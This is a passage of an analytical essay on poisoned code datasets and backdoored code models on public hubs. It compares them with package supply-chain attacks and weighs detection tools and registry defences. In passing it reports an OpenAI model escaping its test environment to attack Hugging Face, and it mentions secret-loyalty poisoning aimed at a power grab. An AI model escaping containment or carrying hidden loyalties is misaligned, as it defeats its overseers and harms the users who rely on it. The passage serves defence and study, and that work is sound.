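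GPT-4 had also written the disguises, so the reviewing model was newer than the attacker's. An attacker today could use a newer model too, and test each row against the likely reviewers before uploading it. They could also put a remark in the row that tells the reviewer the code is safe. Souly and colleagues point out that the developer has one lasting advantage, which is being able to inspect the poisoned rows after the attacker has chosen them. The models that can check a dataset from 2023 keep improving, so a review that found nothing two years ago is worth repeating.

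Combining filters helps only to the extent that they miss different rows. If static analysis missed 42% of the bad rows and a reviewing model missed 20%, about 8% would get past both if the misses were independent, or four of the 50. But an attacker can write rows designed to get past both, as CodeBreaker did with the tools of its time, and up to 20% could then get through.

### Testing the finished model

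People who download a finished model without its training data can't use row filters. Yan and colleagues developed CodeScan, a tool that examines the model instead, using only prompts and the model's answers.

CodeScan relies on the fact that a poisoned model, once it has written the first token of the unsafe code, tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. It takes 20 ordinary pieces of unfinished code, adds the same token to each, and compares the model's continuations. It repeats this for every token in a long list. If many of the continuations have the same structure, a language model checks that structure for a security flaw. Comparing structures instead of exact words matters because a poisoned model may use different variable names each time. Out of 84 poisoned models, CodeScan recovered the unsafe code from 82, while BAIT, an earlier tool that compares words, recovered it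 from only 36, although both tools had the correct first token.

In the full test, on 117 clean and poisoned models, CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. But the test covered only three kinds of flaw, and CodeScan has to be told in advance which flaws to look for, so it would miss a model poisoned with a different one. It also relies on the unsafe code being short and keeping roughly the same structure, which was true of all four attacks in the test. It might do worse against a model that had learned many different ways of making the same mistake, or against an agent whose flaw is a command issued halfway through a long session.

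## Where the comparison between packages and datasets holds and where it fails

The table compares four attacks through packages, one through a model and three through datasets.

| Case | How the attacker gained trust | What the victim did | When harm began | How people found it | What repair required |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| event-stream, 2018 | offered to help a tired maintainer | updated a wallet app's packages | when customers ran the app | a warning about an outdated function | withdrawing the bad versions, fixing the app, moving money to new wallets |
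| misspelled PyPI names, 2023 | imitated well-known names | mistyped a name | during installation | a security company's checks | removing the packages, cleaning machines |
| xz-utils, 2024 | did useful work for two years | installed a pre-release Linux edition | possible once the login program ran | slow failed logins | returning to an older version |
| TanStack, 2026 | hijacked the project's release job | installed a new version | during installation | an outsider's report | removing 84 versions, replacing stolen tokens |
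| Open-OSS/privacy-filter (model), 2026 | copied OpenAI's description, inflated the counts | ran the loader on Windows | within moments | a security company's report | removing the repository, replacing passwords |
| Besthpz/best (dataset), 2024 | made no visible effort | loaded the dataset | during loading | a scan of the whole hub | replacing stolen passwords |
| Hugging Face's servers (dataset), 2026 | needed no trust | processed the dataset automatically | during processing | a language model that sorted security alerts | closing two flaws, rebuilding servers, replacing credentials |
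| code-instruct-cleaned-v2 (dataset), 2025–26 | copied a popular dataset's description | downloaded it, perhaps trained a model | unknown, if at all | its author reported it | removing it, retraining any affected model |

Besthpz/best and the dataset that let an intruder into Hugging Face's servers were much like malicious packages. They ran code and did harm immediately, and people could recognise the attack from the code or its effects. Code-instruct-cleaned-v2 was just as easy to publish, but nobody knows whether it harmed anyone. How well the comparison works therefore depends mostly on whether a dataset runs code or is used to train a model.

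### What packages and datasets have in common

npm, PyPI and Hugging Face all let strangers publish without prior review, so users fall back on names and download counts. A name that someone has trusted once then stays in their program. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for 16,977 Hugging Face models that security scans had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in public code on GitHub. They examined Python files from 817 projects more closely, and none of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from. The simplest pattern passed the name straight to a loading function, as people do with `load_dataset`.

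A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, and the model named most often was a Hugging Face test file, so the 22.1% is better evidence of developers' habits than of danger.

Another similarity is that an install command and a hub's processing server both fetch strangers' files automatically, without anyone looking at them first. The July intrusion apparently involved both. Steininger (2026), in *A Dataset Hacked Hugging Face. The Attacker Was Software*, reports that OpenAI's model escaped from its test environment through the package installer before it attacked the hub with a dataset.

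The comparison is weaker for attacks that exploit overworked volunteers. Many datasets have a single unpaid owner, but that owner needs a stranger's help less than Dominic Tarr or Lasse Collin did.

Nguyen, Le and Babar write that the supply chain for models increasingly resembles the one for packages, and cite Meiklejohn and colleagues, who call the two problems analogous. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, argue that machine-learning projects inherit the risks that xz-utils exposed, because they reuse so many public files. All of this work concerns models, or the templates and settings around them, which a program runs or applies, so it gives less support to the same claim about rows of training data.

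### Updates and copies

A malicious package version can reach existing users because their tools fetch it automatically. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) reconstructed the dependencies of 20,000 sampled JavaScript projects at five dates over a year, without changing the projects' own settings. On average across those dates, and ignoring lockfiles, a project had picked up about 30 new versions that its developers had not chosen. The median was three, since many small projects have few dependencies.

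Someone who fine-tunes a model often downloads a dataset once, mixes it with others and keeps the result, which doesn't change when the original does. Suppose code-instruct-cleaned-v2 had been clean until its owner added the bad rows on 1 January 2026. Going by the monthly figures in *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, 1,040 of the 2,400 downloads would have come before the change and 1,360 after. The earlier users would have stayed safe unless they downloaded the dataset again.

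New versions on the hub may also appear at new addresses. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found gaps in the owners' version histories for 57% of 330 major model versions, partly because owners often gave each release its own repository. People who keep using the old address don't receive the new release. Datasets with "v1" or "v2" in their names probably work the same way. This limits the spread of both attacks and corrections introduced in later releases.

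A training job that starts every week on a newly rented machine and calls `load_dataset` with its default settings is as exposed to a bad change as a project that accepts any version of a package.

### Certain and uncertain harm

An attacker can test a malicious package on their own machine and know what it will do on similar ones. The malicious code in flatmap-stream ran fully only inside Copay, and the xz backdoor worked only on certain Linux systems, but the attackers had chosen those conditions. A poisoned dataset row, however, has an effect only if someone trains a model on it, the model learns the behaviour, later training doesn't remove it, and a user makes a request that triggers it.

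In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), He, Xing and colleagues doubt that attackers can often poison a model through its training data. They argue that the next stage of training, on people's preferences between answers, may overwrite poison from the earlier stage, and that examples in a user's prompt can weaken it further. They also object that researchers rarely justify assuming that attackers can change the training data at all, even though large companies keep their data private and clean it carefully.

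The objection about access is a good one for large companies, but it hardly applies to people who download code datasets from a public hub. He, Xing and colleagues expect those who fine-tune models for their own purposes to collect the data themselves, but the many copies and adaptations of Code Alpaca suggest that plenty of people use datasets others have published.

Doubts that poisoning would survive later training are harder to dismiss, because Souly and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not demonstrated an attack that does so under realistic conditions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this by poisoning the first and largest stage of training, then following the models through three more stages. One kind of poison described the hidden behaviour in words. In a test on models with 4 billion parameters, later training made this attack stronger. Its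 average success rate rose from 1.1% after the first stage to 16.2% after fine-tuning, and was still 12.5% at the end.

The final result ranged from 1.9% to 22.4% across three runs with different random seeds. A second kind of poison, which demonstrated the behaviour instead of declaring it, never averaged more than 0.3% in the same test. An attacker who tested the poison on one model could badly misjudge its effect on someone else's.

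Published success rates can also mislead an attacker who has a particular victim in mind. Some attacks try to change a model's answer to one specific input. Researchers usually report the average success rate over randomly chosen inputs, which hides how hard some of them are to poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a clean model is enough to predict which inputs are easy, so an attacker who doesn't mind which input they affect could do better than the average.

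### Malice and ordinary mistakes

A loading script that decrypts saved passwords and sends them to an unknown server has few innocent explanations, but an answer that stores passwords weakly could easily be a mistake. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) blame the insecure code that AI assistants write partly on vulnerabilities in their training data. They built a safer dataset by keeping only the Python functions in which a checking tool found no flaw, but their aim was to deal with ordinary bad code, not attacks.

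Suppose a dataset of 20,000 rows has 600 that are unsafe by accident and 60 unsafe rows that an attacker added. If the two kinds look alike, an unsafe row found by a reviewer has a one in eleven chance of being the attacker's. The sensible response is to correct or delete the row, and the reviewer would have no particular reason to report it.

Package code can be just as ambiguous. Jia Tan's change to libarchive, for example, used a less safe function. An attacker could put a similar weakness in any package and exploit it later. Attackers probably do this less often because a package also lets them run their own program immediately.

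Some poisoned examples are also plainly malicious to anyone who reads them, such as a recorded session in which a coding agent deletes the user's working folder. At the other extreme, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that a defender can't filter out even after learning exactly how the attacker placed it.

### Removing a package and retraining a model

After an attack on a package, users can usually go back to the previous version, although they still need to replace any stolen passwords. Copies of the malicious version may survive, as the xz backdoor did on Docker Hub, but replacing the library removes the malicious code. Deleting a poisoned dataset, however, does not change models already trained on it.

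The obvious remedy is to make the model forget the bad rows, which researchers call machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition. If D is all the training data and F is the part to forget, the corrected model should be practically indistinguishable from the result of

Train(D \ F)

which means training again on everything except F. A model that merely stops showing the bad behaviour in a test doesn't meet this standard. They cite experiments in which a little more training, or storing the weights less precisely, brought back information that a model seemed to have forgotten. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) concludes that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

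Retraining works reliably only if F includes all the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any that go undetected will put the trigger back into the new model. Their experiments used image models, but the problem is the same for code. If a developer deleted only the rows that Semgrep flagged and then retrained, the new model would still learn from the poisoned rows that Semgrep missed.

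The developer of a small fine-tuned model can return to the original model and repeat the training, perhaps in a few hours. Learning that this is necessary is harder, since Hugging Face reportedly had no way to contact the people who had downloaded code-instruct-cleaned-v2. Others may also have built on the affected model. Nguyen and colleagues found that 136 of their flagged models had served as the starting point for 419 others, only 43 of which were flagged themselves.

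Withdrawn data can stay in use for years. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers keep using withdrawn datasets, even in peer-reviewed papers, and that three of six prominent withdrawals were made without a stated reason. Retracted scientific papers also remain in datasets. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of research papers, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

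### Quick money and slow returns

Attackers who take over a package can start making money the same day. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) uses Ultralytics, a Python package for recognising objects in images, as its main example. Attackers published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, which earned them money as soon as the malicious program ran. Users noticed the mining and worked out the cause together on GitHub, so the income probably didn't last long.

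If people download a malicious package 2,400 times and its install hook runs on 80% of the machines, the attacker can search 1,920 of them for passwords within seconds. A poisoned dataset with the same number of downloads would lead to 120 models that people use, if one download in 20 produces such a model. If half of these models learn the flaw and half of those keep it through later training, 30 flawed models remain. There would be three vulnerable programs if one in ten of these models writes the flaw into a program on the public internet. The attacker would still have to find those programs, months later, and turn the flaw into money.

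These rates are guesses. More generous ones would give more programs, but the attacker would still have to wait and search. A poisoned coding agent like those of Syros and colleagues could avoid the search by connecting the victim's machine directly to the attacker. Publishing a dataset also costs almost nothing, so even a poor return might satisfy someone who can automate the work.

Some attackers do not seek quick money, and Jia Tan's campaign lasted more than two years. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, considers an attacker who poisons training data to give advanced AI systems a secret loyalty and later uses them to seize power. Such an attacker would accept a long delay. But the scenario is speculative, and one code dataset on a public hub would be an unreliable way to reach the most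 advanced systems.

### Why nobody knows of a victim

No poisoned code dataset on a public hub is publicly known to have harmed its users. The security company Vectra AI checked surveys and analyst reports for figures on how often data poisoning happens, and reports in *Data poisoning* that it found none. But Lakera, which sells security products for AI, writes that poisoning "has moved from theory to practice". Its examples include hidden prompts in the comments of code on GitHub. Such prompts could get into training data, but they don't show that a dataset on a hub has harmed the people who used it.

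The silence could mean that attackers don't bother with poisoning, or that nobody notices when they do. How much it tells us depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If there have been k attacks, and each had an independent chance q of becoming known, the chance that none is known is

(1 − q)ᵏ

With ten attacks and q at 50%, the chance of silence is about one in a thousand, so silence would be strong evidence against ten attacks. With q at 5%, the chance is about 60%, so silence would be very weak evidence.

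There are reasons to think q is low. A poisoned row doesn't crash anything or slow down a login, and someone who finds it may take it for a mistake. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found unintentional backdoors in web image data that developers had already used to train popular open models. This shows that a backdoor can get into widely used models without people noticing. Code-instruct-cleaned-v2 is further evidence that q is low if the account is true, though it is only one dataset.

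Attackers' choice of methods supports the other explanation, that poisoning a dataset brings a poor return. Those caught on Hugging Face mostly stole passwords or opened remote connections. This evidence is biased, because such attacks are easier to catch. Still, the same people could have uploaded poisoned rows for free, but instead they went to the trouble of writing malware and evading scanners. For ordinary criminals, the poor return is probably the main reason there are no known cases. A patient attacker with plenty of money would choose a method that people are unlikely to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such attacker has poisoned a dataset.

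Researchers could measure q directly. With the hub's permission, they could publish 20 datasets containing harmless but recognisable flaws and count how many outsiders report. If outsiders reported 15, the lack of known attacks would be much more informative. If they reported none, q would probably be below about 14% for datasets of that kind.

The 2026 account contains two smaller leads. Its writer put a GitHub username in the descriptions of the 50 bad functions, so a model that repeated the name in similar code might have trained on them. The writer also saw three new datasets with similar names, such as code-instruct-cleaned-v3, from accounts with no other activity, but didn't download them and so couldn't check whether they contained the same kind of flaw.

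Audits of finished models would be a more general test. *ToxScreen* (2026) studies how to detect poisoning without the training data and releases its poisoned models so that others can test detectors on them. Some of these models scored unusually on tests of truthfulness or became easy to jailbreak, which might give an auditor a first sign of poisoning.

Suppose that auditors examine n randomly chosen code models with a tool that detects a share d of the poisoned ones, and find nothing. They could then be about 95% confident that the poisoned share is below

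3 / (n × d)

If auditors checked 1,000 models with a tool that detects 80% of poisoned ones and found none, the share of poisoned models would probably be below about 0.4%. That would support the view that few attackers try, or that few succeed. If the auditors found several poisoned models, it would show that people had been failing to notice them.

The auditors would still have to tell an attack from ordinary bad code. Insecure answers that appear only when a prompt mentions one company would be strong evidence of intent, although the accidental backdoors in image data show that a trigger alone isn't proof. If the auditors could identify the dataset and its repository were still online, the commit history might show who added the rows and when. The code-instruct-cleaned-v2 repository is no longer online.

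## Which package-registry defences would protect code datasets

Package registries have responded to attacks with stricter logins, safer ways to publish and tools that control which versions users install. Most of these measures protect integrity, meaning that users get the file the real publisher released. Integrity doesn't guarantee that the publisher or the contents are trustworthy. The malicious releases of xz-utils had integrity, because a genuine maintainer had made and signed them. Similarly, a user can download a dataset exactly as its owner published it and still get 50 poisoned rows.

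### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app or a tap on a hardware key. Nesbitt (2026), in *two factor authentication across package registries*, compared 25 registries and found that only PyPI and NuGet require it of everyone. PyPI has done so since January 2024. npm requires it for publishing, but a maintainer can create a token that skips the check, because an automated build can't tap a key.

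The rule did not end account theft on PyPI. In July 2025, a phishing attack fooled four users, and the attacker used their accounts to create two tokens and upload two releases of the package num2words, according to Mike Fiedler, PyPI's security engineer. A fake login page can pass a code from an app on to the real site, but it can't do this with a hardware key, which works only with the real site. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had set up a method that resists phishing (PyPI, 2025).

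The security company ReversingLabs counted 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, down from 1,575 the year before (Security Boulevard, *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025*, 2026). The two-factor login rule probably doesn't explain most of this drop, because most malicious packages come from accounts that attackers open themselves, and they can set up a second factor too. Some attackers may have moved to npm, which had 90% of the malicious activity in the same count.

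Hugging Face offers two-factor login to everyone, including dataset owners, but its *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* presents this as optional and describes only codes from an app. Someone who loses their phone can prove their identity to support staff with an access token, so a thief with both the password and a token might persuade support staff to let them past the second factor. Organisations on paid plans can require their members to use two-factor login, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*.

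Two-factor authentication might well have prevented the takeover of the ctx package in 2022, when the attacker registered the maintainer's expired email domain and used it to reset the password. It would not have helped Dominic Tarr, who gave his publishing rights away, and it would not help a dataset owner whose write token a worm finds in a text file.

### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing lets automated releases work without a long-lived token. The owner tells the registry which build job may publish, such as publish.yml in a particular GitHub repository. Each time the job runs, GitHub issues a signed statement that identifies it. The registry checks the signature, compares the details with the owner's settings and returns a short-lived token, which expires after 15 minutes on PyPI. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used the method by the end of 2025, and it accounted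 for over 20% of that year's uploads.

Trusted publishing can prevent the kind of token theft that compromised litellm, a package for calling language models, in March 2026. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained litellm's PyPI token. They then published versions of litellm that stole passwords and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that litellm has since adopted trusted publishing, which leaves no long-lived token to steal. An attacker who hijacks the build job can still publish, as happened at TanStack, and PyPI's *security model* advises maintainers to guard a trusted publisher as they would a token.

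Hugging Face introduced its version of trusted publishing in June 2026. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* lists datasets as well as models, although the title of the announcement, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), mentions only models. The token lasts an hour and can change only one repository. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains that the hub attributes the upload to a system user and records which build job it came from. If an owner always published this way, a commit under their personal name would be a reason for suspicion.

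PyPI also checks the GitHub owner's ID number, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, so a stranger who re-registers a deleted GitHub name can't publish. The example in Hugging Face's documentation matches only the names of the repository, branch and job, which could leave datasets open to that attack. Anyone with write access to a dataset can also add a trusted publisher, so a new owner should check the list of trusted publishers as well as the list of people. A recent audit of PyPI found a related fault, in which transferred projects silently kept old permissions (Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*).

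The method suits a dataset that a program rebuilds every week, but it offers little to the many owners of small datasets who upload a file once from a laptop. A newer feature may be more useful to them. Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can submit it to the hub, which cancels it at once and emails the owner. With this feature, Lasso's researchers could have cancelled the 1,600 working tokens they found in 2023.

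npm went further in May 2026 with staged publishing. The build job uploads a version to a holding area, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. This would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, since someone would have had to approve 84 versions that nobody had planned. New trusted-publishing setups on npm have allowed staged uploads by default since September, and the maintainer decides whether to allow direct ones as well, according to npm's *trusted publishers*. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announces that tokens which skip the second factor will lose direct publishing too, with January 2027 as the target.

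The closest equivalent on Hugging Face is a pull request, but an attacker with a stolen write token can skip it and commit directly to "main".

### Pinning a dataset

Users can pin a download without any change to the registry. A Python lockfile lists each package version with the hash of its file. The installer recomputes the hash after downloading and rejects a file that doesn't match. The command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so PyPI doesn't count its output as a lockfile.

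The litellm attack gives a rough measure of how much pinning versions helps. People normally install litellm 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, and the malicious versions were available for 152 minutes. At that rate, there would have been about 260,000 installations, but PyPI counted only about 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version. The others presumably escaped because their projects asked for an older version.

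A lockfile protects a project only until someone updates it. Copay's developers picked up the malicious flatmap-stream when they accidentally updated everything.

For Code Alpaca, loading by name and loading by commit look like this:

```python
load_dataset("sahil2801/CodeAlpaca-20k")
load_dataset("sahil2801/CodeAlpaca-20k", revision="<commit hash>")
```

The first line loads the latest commit on "main", while the second always loads the same commit. A user can copy that commit's 40-character hash from the history on the dataset's page. The hash depends on the contents of every file, the earlier history, and the commit's author, date and message, so in practice nobody can change a row without changing the hash.

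Pinning to a tag such as "v1" is weaker than pinning to a commit, because anyone with write access can move the tag to another commit. In the Trivy attack, the intruders pushed malicious commits to 76 of the 77 version tags of the scanner's GitHub add-on, according to Akamai.

In the table, commit A is the version that the user originally chose.

| What happens | Loaded by name | Loaded by the tag "v1" | Loaded by A's hash |
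|--|--|--|--|
| A thief adds a malicious commit | the malicious rows | A's rows, unless the thief moves the tag | A's rows |
| A stranger reclaims the deleted account name | the stranger's rows | the stranger's rows if they create the same tag, otherwise an error | an error, or A's original rows |
| A was poisoned from the start | the poisoned rows | the poisoned rows | the poisoned rows |
| The owner later removes A's poisoned rows | the corrected rows | the poisoned rows, until the owner moves the tag | the poisoned rows |

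A stranger who takes over the name could make the hash work again by uploading a complete copy of the old repository's history, but the hash would then lead to the original rows.

The last two cases show the drawback of pinning. A hash preserves a bad version as well as a good one, so someone who pinned code-instruct-cleaned-v2 would have received the same 50 bad examples on every download. A pinned user also misses legitimate corrections. Larson tells Python developers to "audit & pin", and the order matters because pinning doesn't fix problems that the audit missed.

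A dataset pin is also slightly weaker than a lockfile. pip checks the file it receives, while `load_dataset` largely relies on the hub to send the files that belong to the commit. If the July intruder had altered the hub's storage, a user who had pinned the dataset might not have noticed. A laboratory can protect itself by recording the hash of each data file and keeping its own copy of the data. The copy also helps if the owner deletes the repository.

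Users should also be careful where they get a hash. One from a stranger's tutorial might belong to a pull request that the owner never approved, even though the address would still show the owner's name.

It is unknown how many people pin datasets. In their study of model reuse, Jiang and colleagues list pinning, or fetching by commit hash, among the hub's protections, but they could not easily measure how often people do it because it happens on users' own machines.

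### Waiting for others to find the attack

An installer with a waiting period, or dependency cooldown, ignores package versions published in the last few days. Some early cooldowns had little to do with security. Depfu, a service that proposes package updates, added delays in 2019 to send developers fewer proposals, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). Between September 2025 and February 2026, npm and several other JavaScript and Python installers added cooldown settings (Willison, 2026).

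Three days is a common waiting period for new package versions, and GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, now uses it by default. Malicious versions of popular packages are often removed within hours. In September 2025, poisoned versions of chalk, debug and other packages, with more than 2 billion weekly downloads between them, were available for about two hours. GitHub reviewed 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026 and judged that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones. A three-day wait would not have stopped event-stream, where the malicious code stayed up for seven weeks, or xz-utils, where it took about five weeks to find.

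How long to wait depends on how quickly somebody finds the attack. If discovery takes τ days on average and is equally likely at any moment, a wait of W days is long enough with probability

1 − e^(−W/τ)

A three-day wait almost always works against an attack that people find in three hours on average. Code-instruct-cleaned-v2 stayed online for about six months, and its author knew of no outsider who had noticed anything. Even if people found poisoned rows in six months on average, a three-day wait would be long enough in fewer than 2% of cases, and a 30-day wait in about 15%.

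Hugging Face does not seem to offer a waiting period for datasets. A user can get the same effect by pinning a commit from last month instead of today's. This could help if an attacker changes a dataset and the owner quickly notices, but it is a poor defence against subtle poisoning.

Waiting to install updates also delays fixes. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, avoid this by letting security updates through immediately. To do so, they need a reliable list of known flaws, and no such list seems to exist for datasets.

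Another objection is that if everyone waited, nobody would be left to find the problem. Worried users sent PyPI 13 reports about litellm, for example. Losing such reports might matter little for packages because security companies scan new releases without waiting, though Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that scanners find only what someone has written rules for. Hardly anyone seems to be checking new dataset rows for unsafe code.

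### Name checks and their false alarms

npm blocks new names that are too close to those of popular packages, and PyPI has flagged suspicious names when users create projects since 2025. Both would have made the 2023 campaign of misspelled names harder to run.

Attacks are hard to separate from honest similarities between package names. Jiang and colleagues, who built the detector TypoSmart, write that only about 0.1% of the warnings from earlier tools concerned malware. TypoSmart compares names by meaning as well as spelling, then checks other details, such as whether the packages share a maintainer. This cut false alarms by 70.4%. With the same cut, a tool that had one real find in 1,000 warnings would have about one in 300. TypoSmart contributed to the removal of 3,658 packages in one month at the company that used it.

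Hugging Face's list of security features includes no check for similar names. TypoSmart covers models on the hub and could presumably cover datasets too, but some of its rules would need to change. One rule treats a package as a harmless copy if its description and files closely match the original and contain no malicious edits. Code-instruct-cleaned-v2 had a copied description and no malware, so this rule might have treated it as harmless, but a stricter rule would flag many honest copies.

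### Quarantine

Quarantine hides a suspect project while staff decide what to do. On PyPI, nobody can install a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. Before 2024, administrators could only delete a project, which was very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports about 140 quarantined projects between August and December of that year. PyPI removed all of them except one, whose owner had broken the rules by disguising its code and agreed to fix it.

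False alarms were rare, but people had reviewed the reports by hand. PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time and otherwise depended on volunteers, who often handled reports at night or at weekends. In 2025 it received more than 2,000 malware reports and dealt with 66% of them within four hours.

PyPI has since automated part of the process, so that reports from trusted researchers can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. In March 2026, such reports triggered the quarantine of telnyx, another package that the litellm attackers compromised. The quarantine came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, over an hour longer than litellm's took. An automatic quarantine still has to wait for people to send enough reports.

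Hugging Face's malware scans also cover datasets. According to *Malware Scanning*, the hub shows a warning if it finds something unsafe, and the repository appears safe again once the owner removes the file. A warning is weaker than quarantine because people can ignore it, and programs that download files don't load the page where it appears. The removed file may also remain in the repository's history, where someone who pinned the old commit could still download it. Hugging Face can also disable a repository, as it did with the malicious GGUF models in November 2026.

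A real quarantine would have limited the harm from Besthpz/best if a scanner or a user had noticed the password theft. For code-instruct-cleaned-v2, discovery took longer than removal. Staff would also find poisoned rows harder to judge than malware. Hiding a popular dataset over a false report would interrupt training jobs that depended on it, and a rival could send such reports on purpose.

### Public records and recalls

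When a registry deletes a malicious package, people who already installed it need a way to find out. OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, keeps machine-readable records. OSV's *MAL-2024-10727* (2024) covers "huggingface-hubs", a PyPI package whose name resembles that of Hugging Face's own library, huggingface_hub. The record lists the affected version (95.6), a web domain that the package contacted, and the reasons for the listing. A company can check its lockfiles against such records to find out within minutes whether it has installed a listed package.

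The same record shows that it can be unclear whether a package is malicious. The package only sent its author the computer's name, the username and a folder path. One of the two sources behind the entry classes it as probably a security test, though the title still calls the code malicious. GitHub published more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day, and someone has to collect and check these reports.

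Malicious datasets seem to have no comparable public record. Such a record could list the dataset's address, the affected commits and a hash of each bad row. For code-instruct-cleaned-v2 that would be 50 hashes, and anyone who had merged the data into a larger collection could search for them. An exact hash would miss a row after even a small edit, so the record would also need a description of the unsafe code. It might be better to record what is wrong with the code and leave the motive open, because accusing an owner of poisoning could be unfair if the rows were unsafe by accident.

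A recall notice would also reach people who don't search for records. Hugging Face reportedly could not reach them about code-instruct-cleaned-v2. The hub could let users subscribe to warnings about a dataset, or `load_dataset` could check a list of recalled commits and print a warning. The `load_dataset` check would also warn users who had pinned a bad version. It would not reach someone who trained a model last year and never loads the data again, unless the model's page names the dataset and its commit. Asking every user for an email address would reach more people, but many would dislike giving up their privacy to download a public file.

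### Genuine files with bad rows

Signed commits give stronger proof of who changed a dataset. Git checks who may upload to a repository but not who wrote each commit, so anyone with upload access can list somebody else's name and email address as the author. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a commit attributed to Elon Musk. A signature made with a private key prevents this impersonation, and the hub marks a commit "Verified" when its signature matches a key on the user's account.

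Signing commits is optional, and in August 2022 Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). There seems to be no count for datasets. In an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user could not repeat the hub's signature check on their own computer because the hub did not publish every user's public key.

A thief who has only a token can't sign as the owner. But a worm might find the signing key on the same machine as the token, and a dishonest maintainer can produce valid signatures.

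The table applies the defences to three possible attacks on people who want to use Code Alpaca. An attacker uses a stolen token to change Code Alpaca's rows, a contributor the owner trusts adds poisoned rows, or a stranger publishes a new dataset that was poisoned from the start.

| Defence | Thief with a token | Trusted helper | Stranger's new dataset |
|--|--|--|--|
| two-factor login | no | no | no |
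| trusted publishing | yes, if no write token remains to steal | no | no |
| signed commits | yes, if users check and the thief lacks the key | no | no |
| pinning an older commit | yes | yes | no |
| name check | no | no | only if the name looks suspicious |
| waiting, quarantine or a public record | only if someone notices the bad rows | only if someone notices the bad rows | only if someone notices the bad rows |

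Two-factor login, trusted publishing, signatures and pinning protect integrity. Pinning also stops the trusted helper, but only because the user keeps the rows from before the helper arrived. The defences in the last row could deal with untrustworthy data, but only after somebody else has judged it untrustworthy. Scanners and security companies often make that judgement about packages within hours. Judging a dataset requires someone to read or filter its rows, and the filters researchers have tested miss many unsafe ones.

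Records of where data came from can make that judgement easier. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 carried an attestation, a signed record that links a file to the publisher or build job that released it. This helps with a case like xz-utils, where the release archive differed from the public source, but a dataset needs more detail. A useful record would give, for each row, the original web page or the model and prompt that produced the answer. If reviewers found 20 bad rows from one contributor, they could then remove that person's other rows. Ten of the 12 practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed complained of missing details about models, so dataset owners may not keep such records either. An attacker can also invent them, much as code-instruct-cleaned-v2 carried a misleading description.
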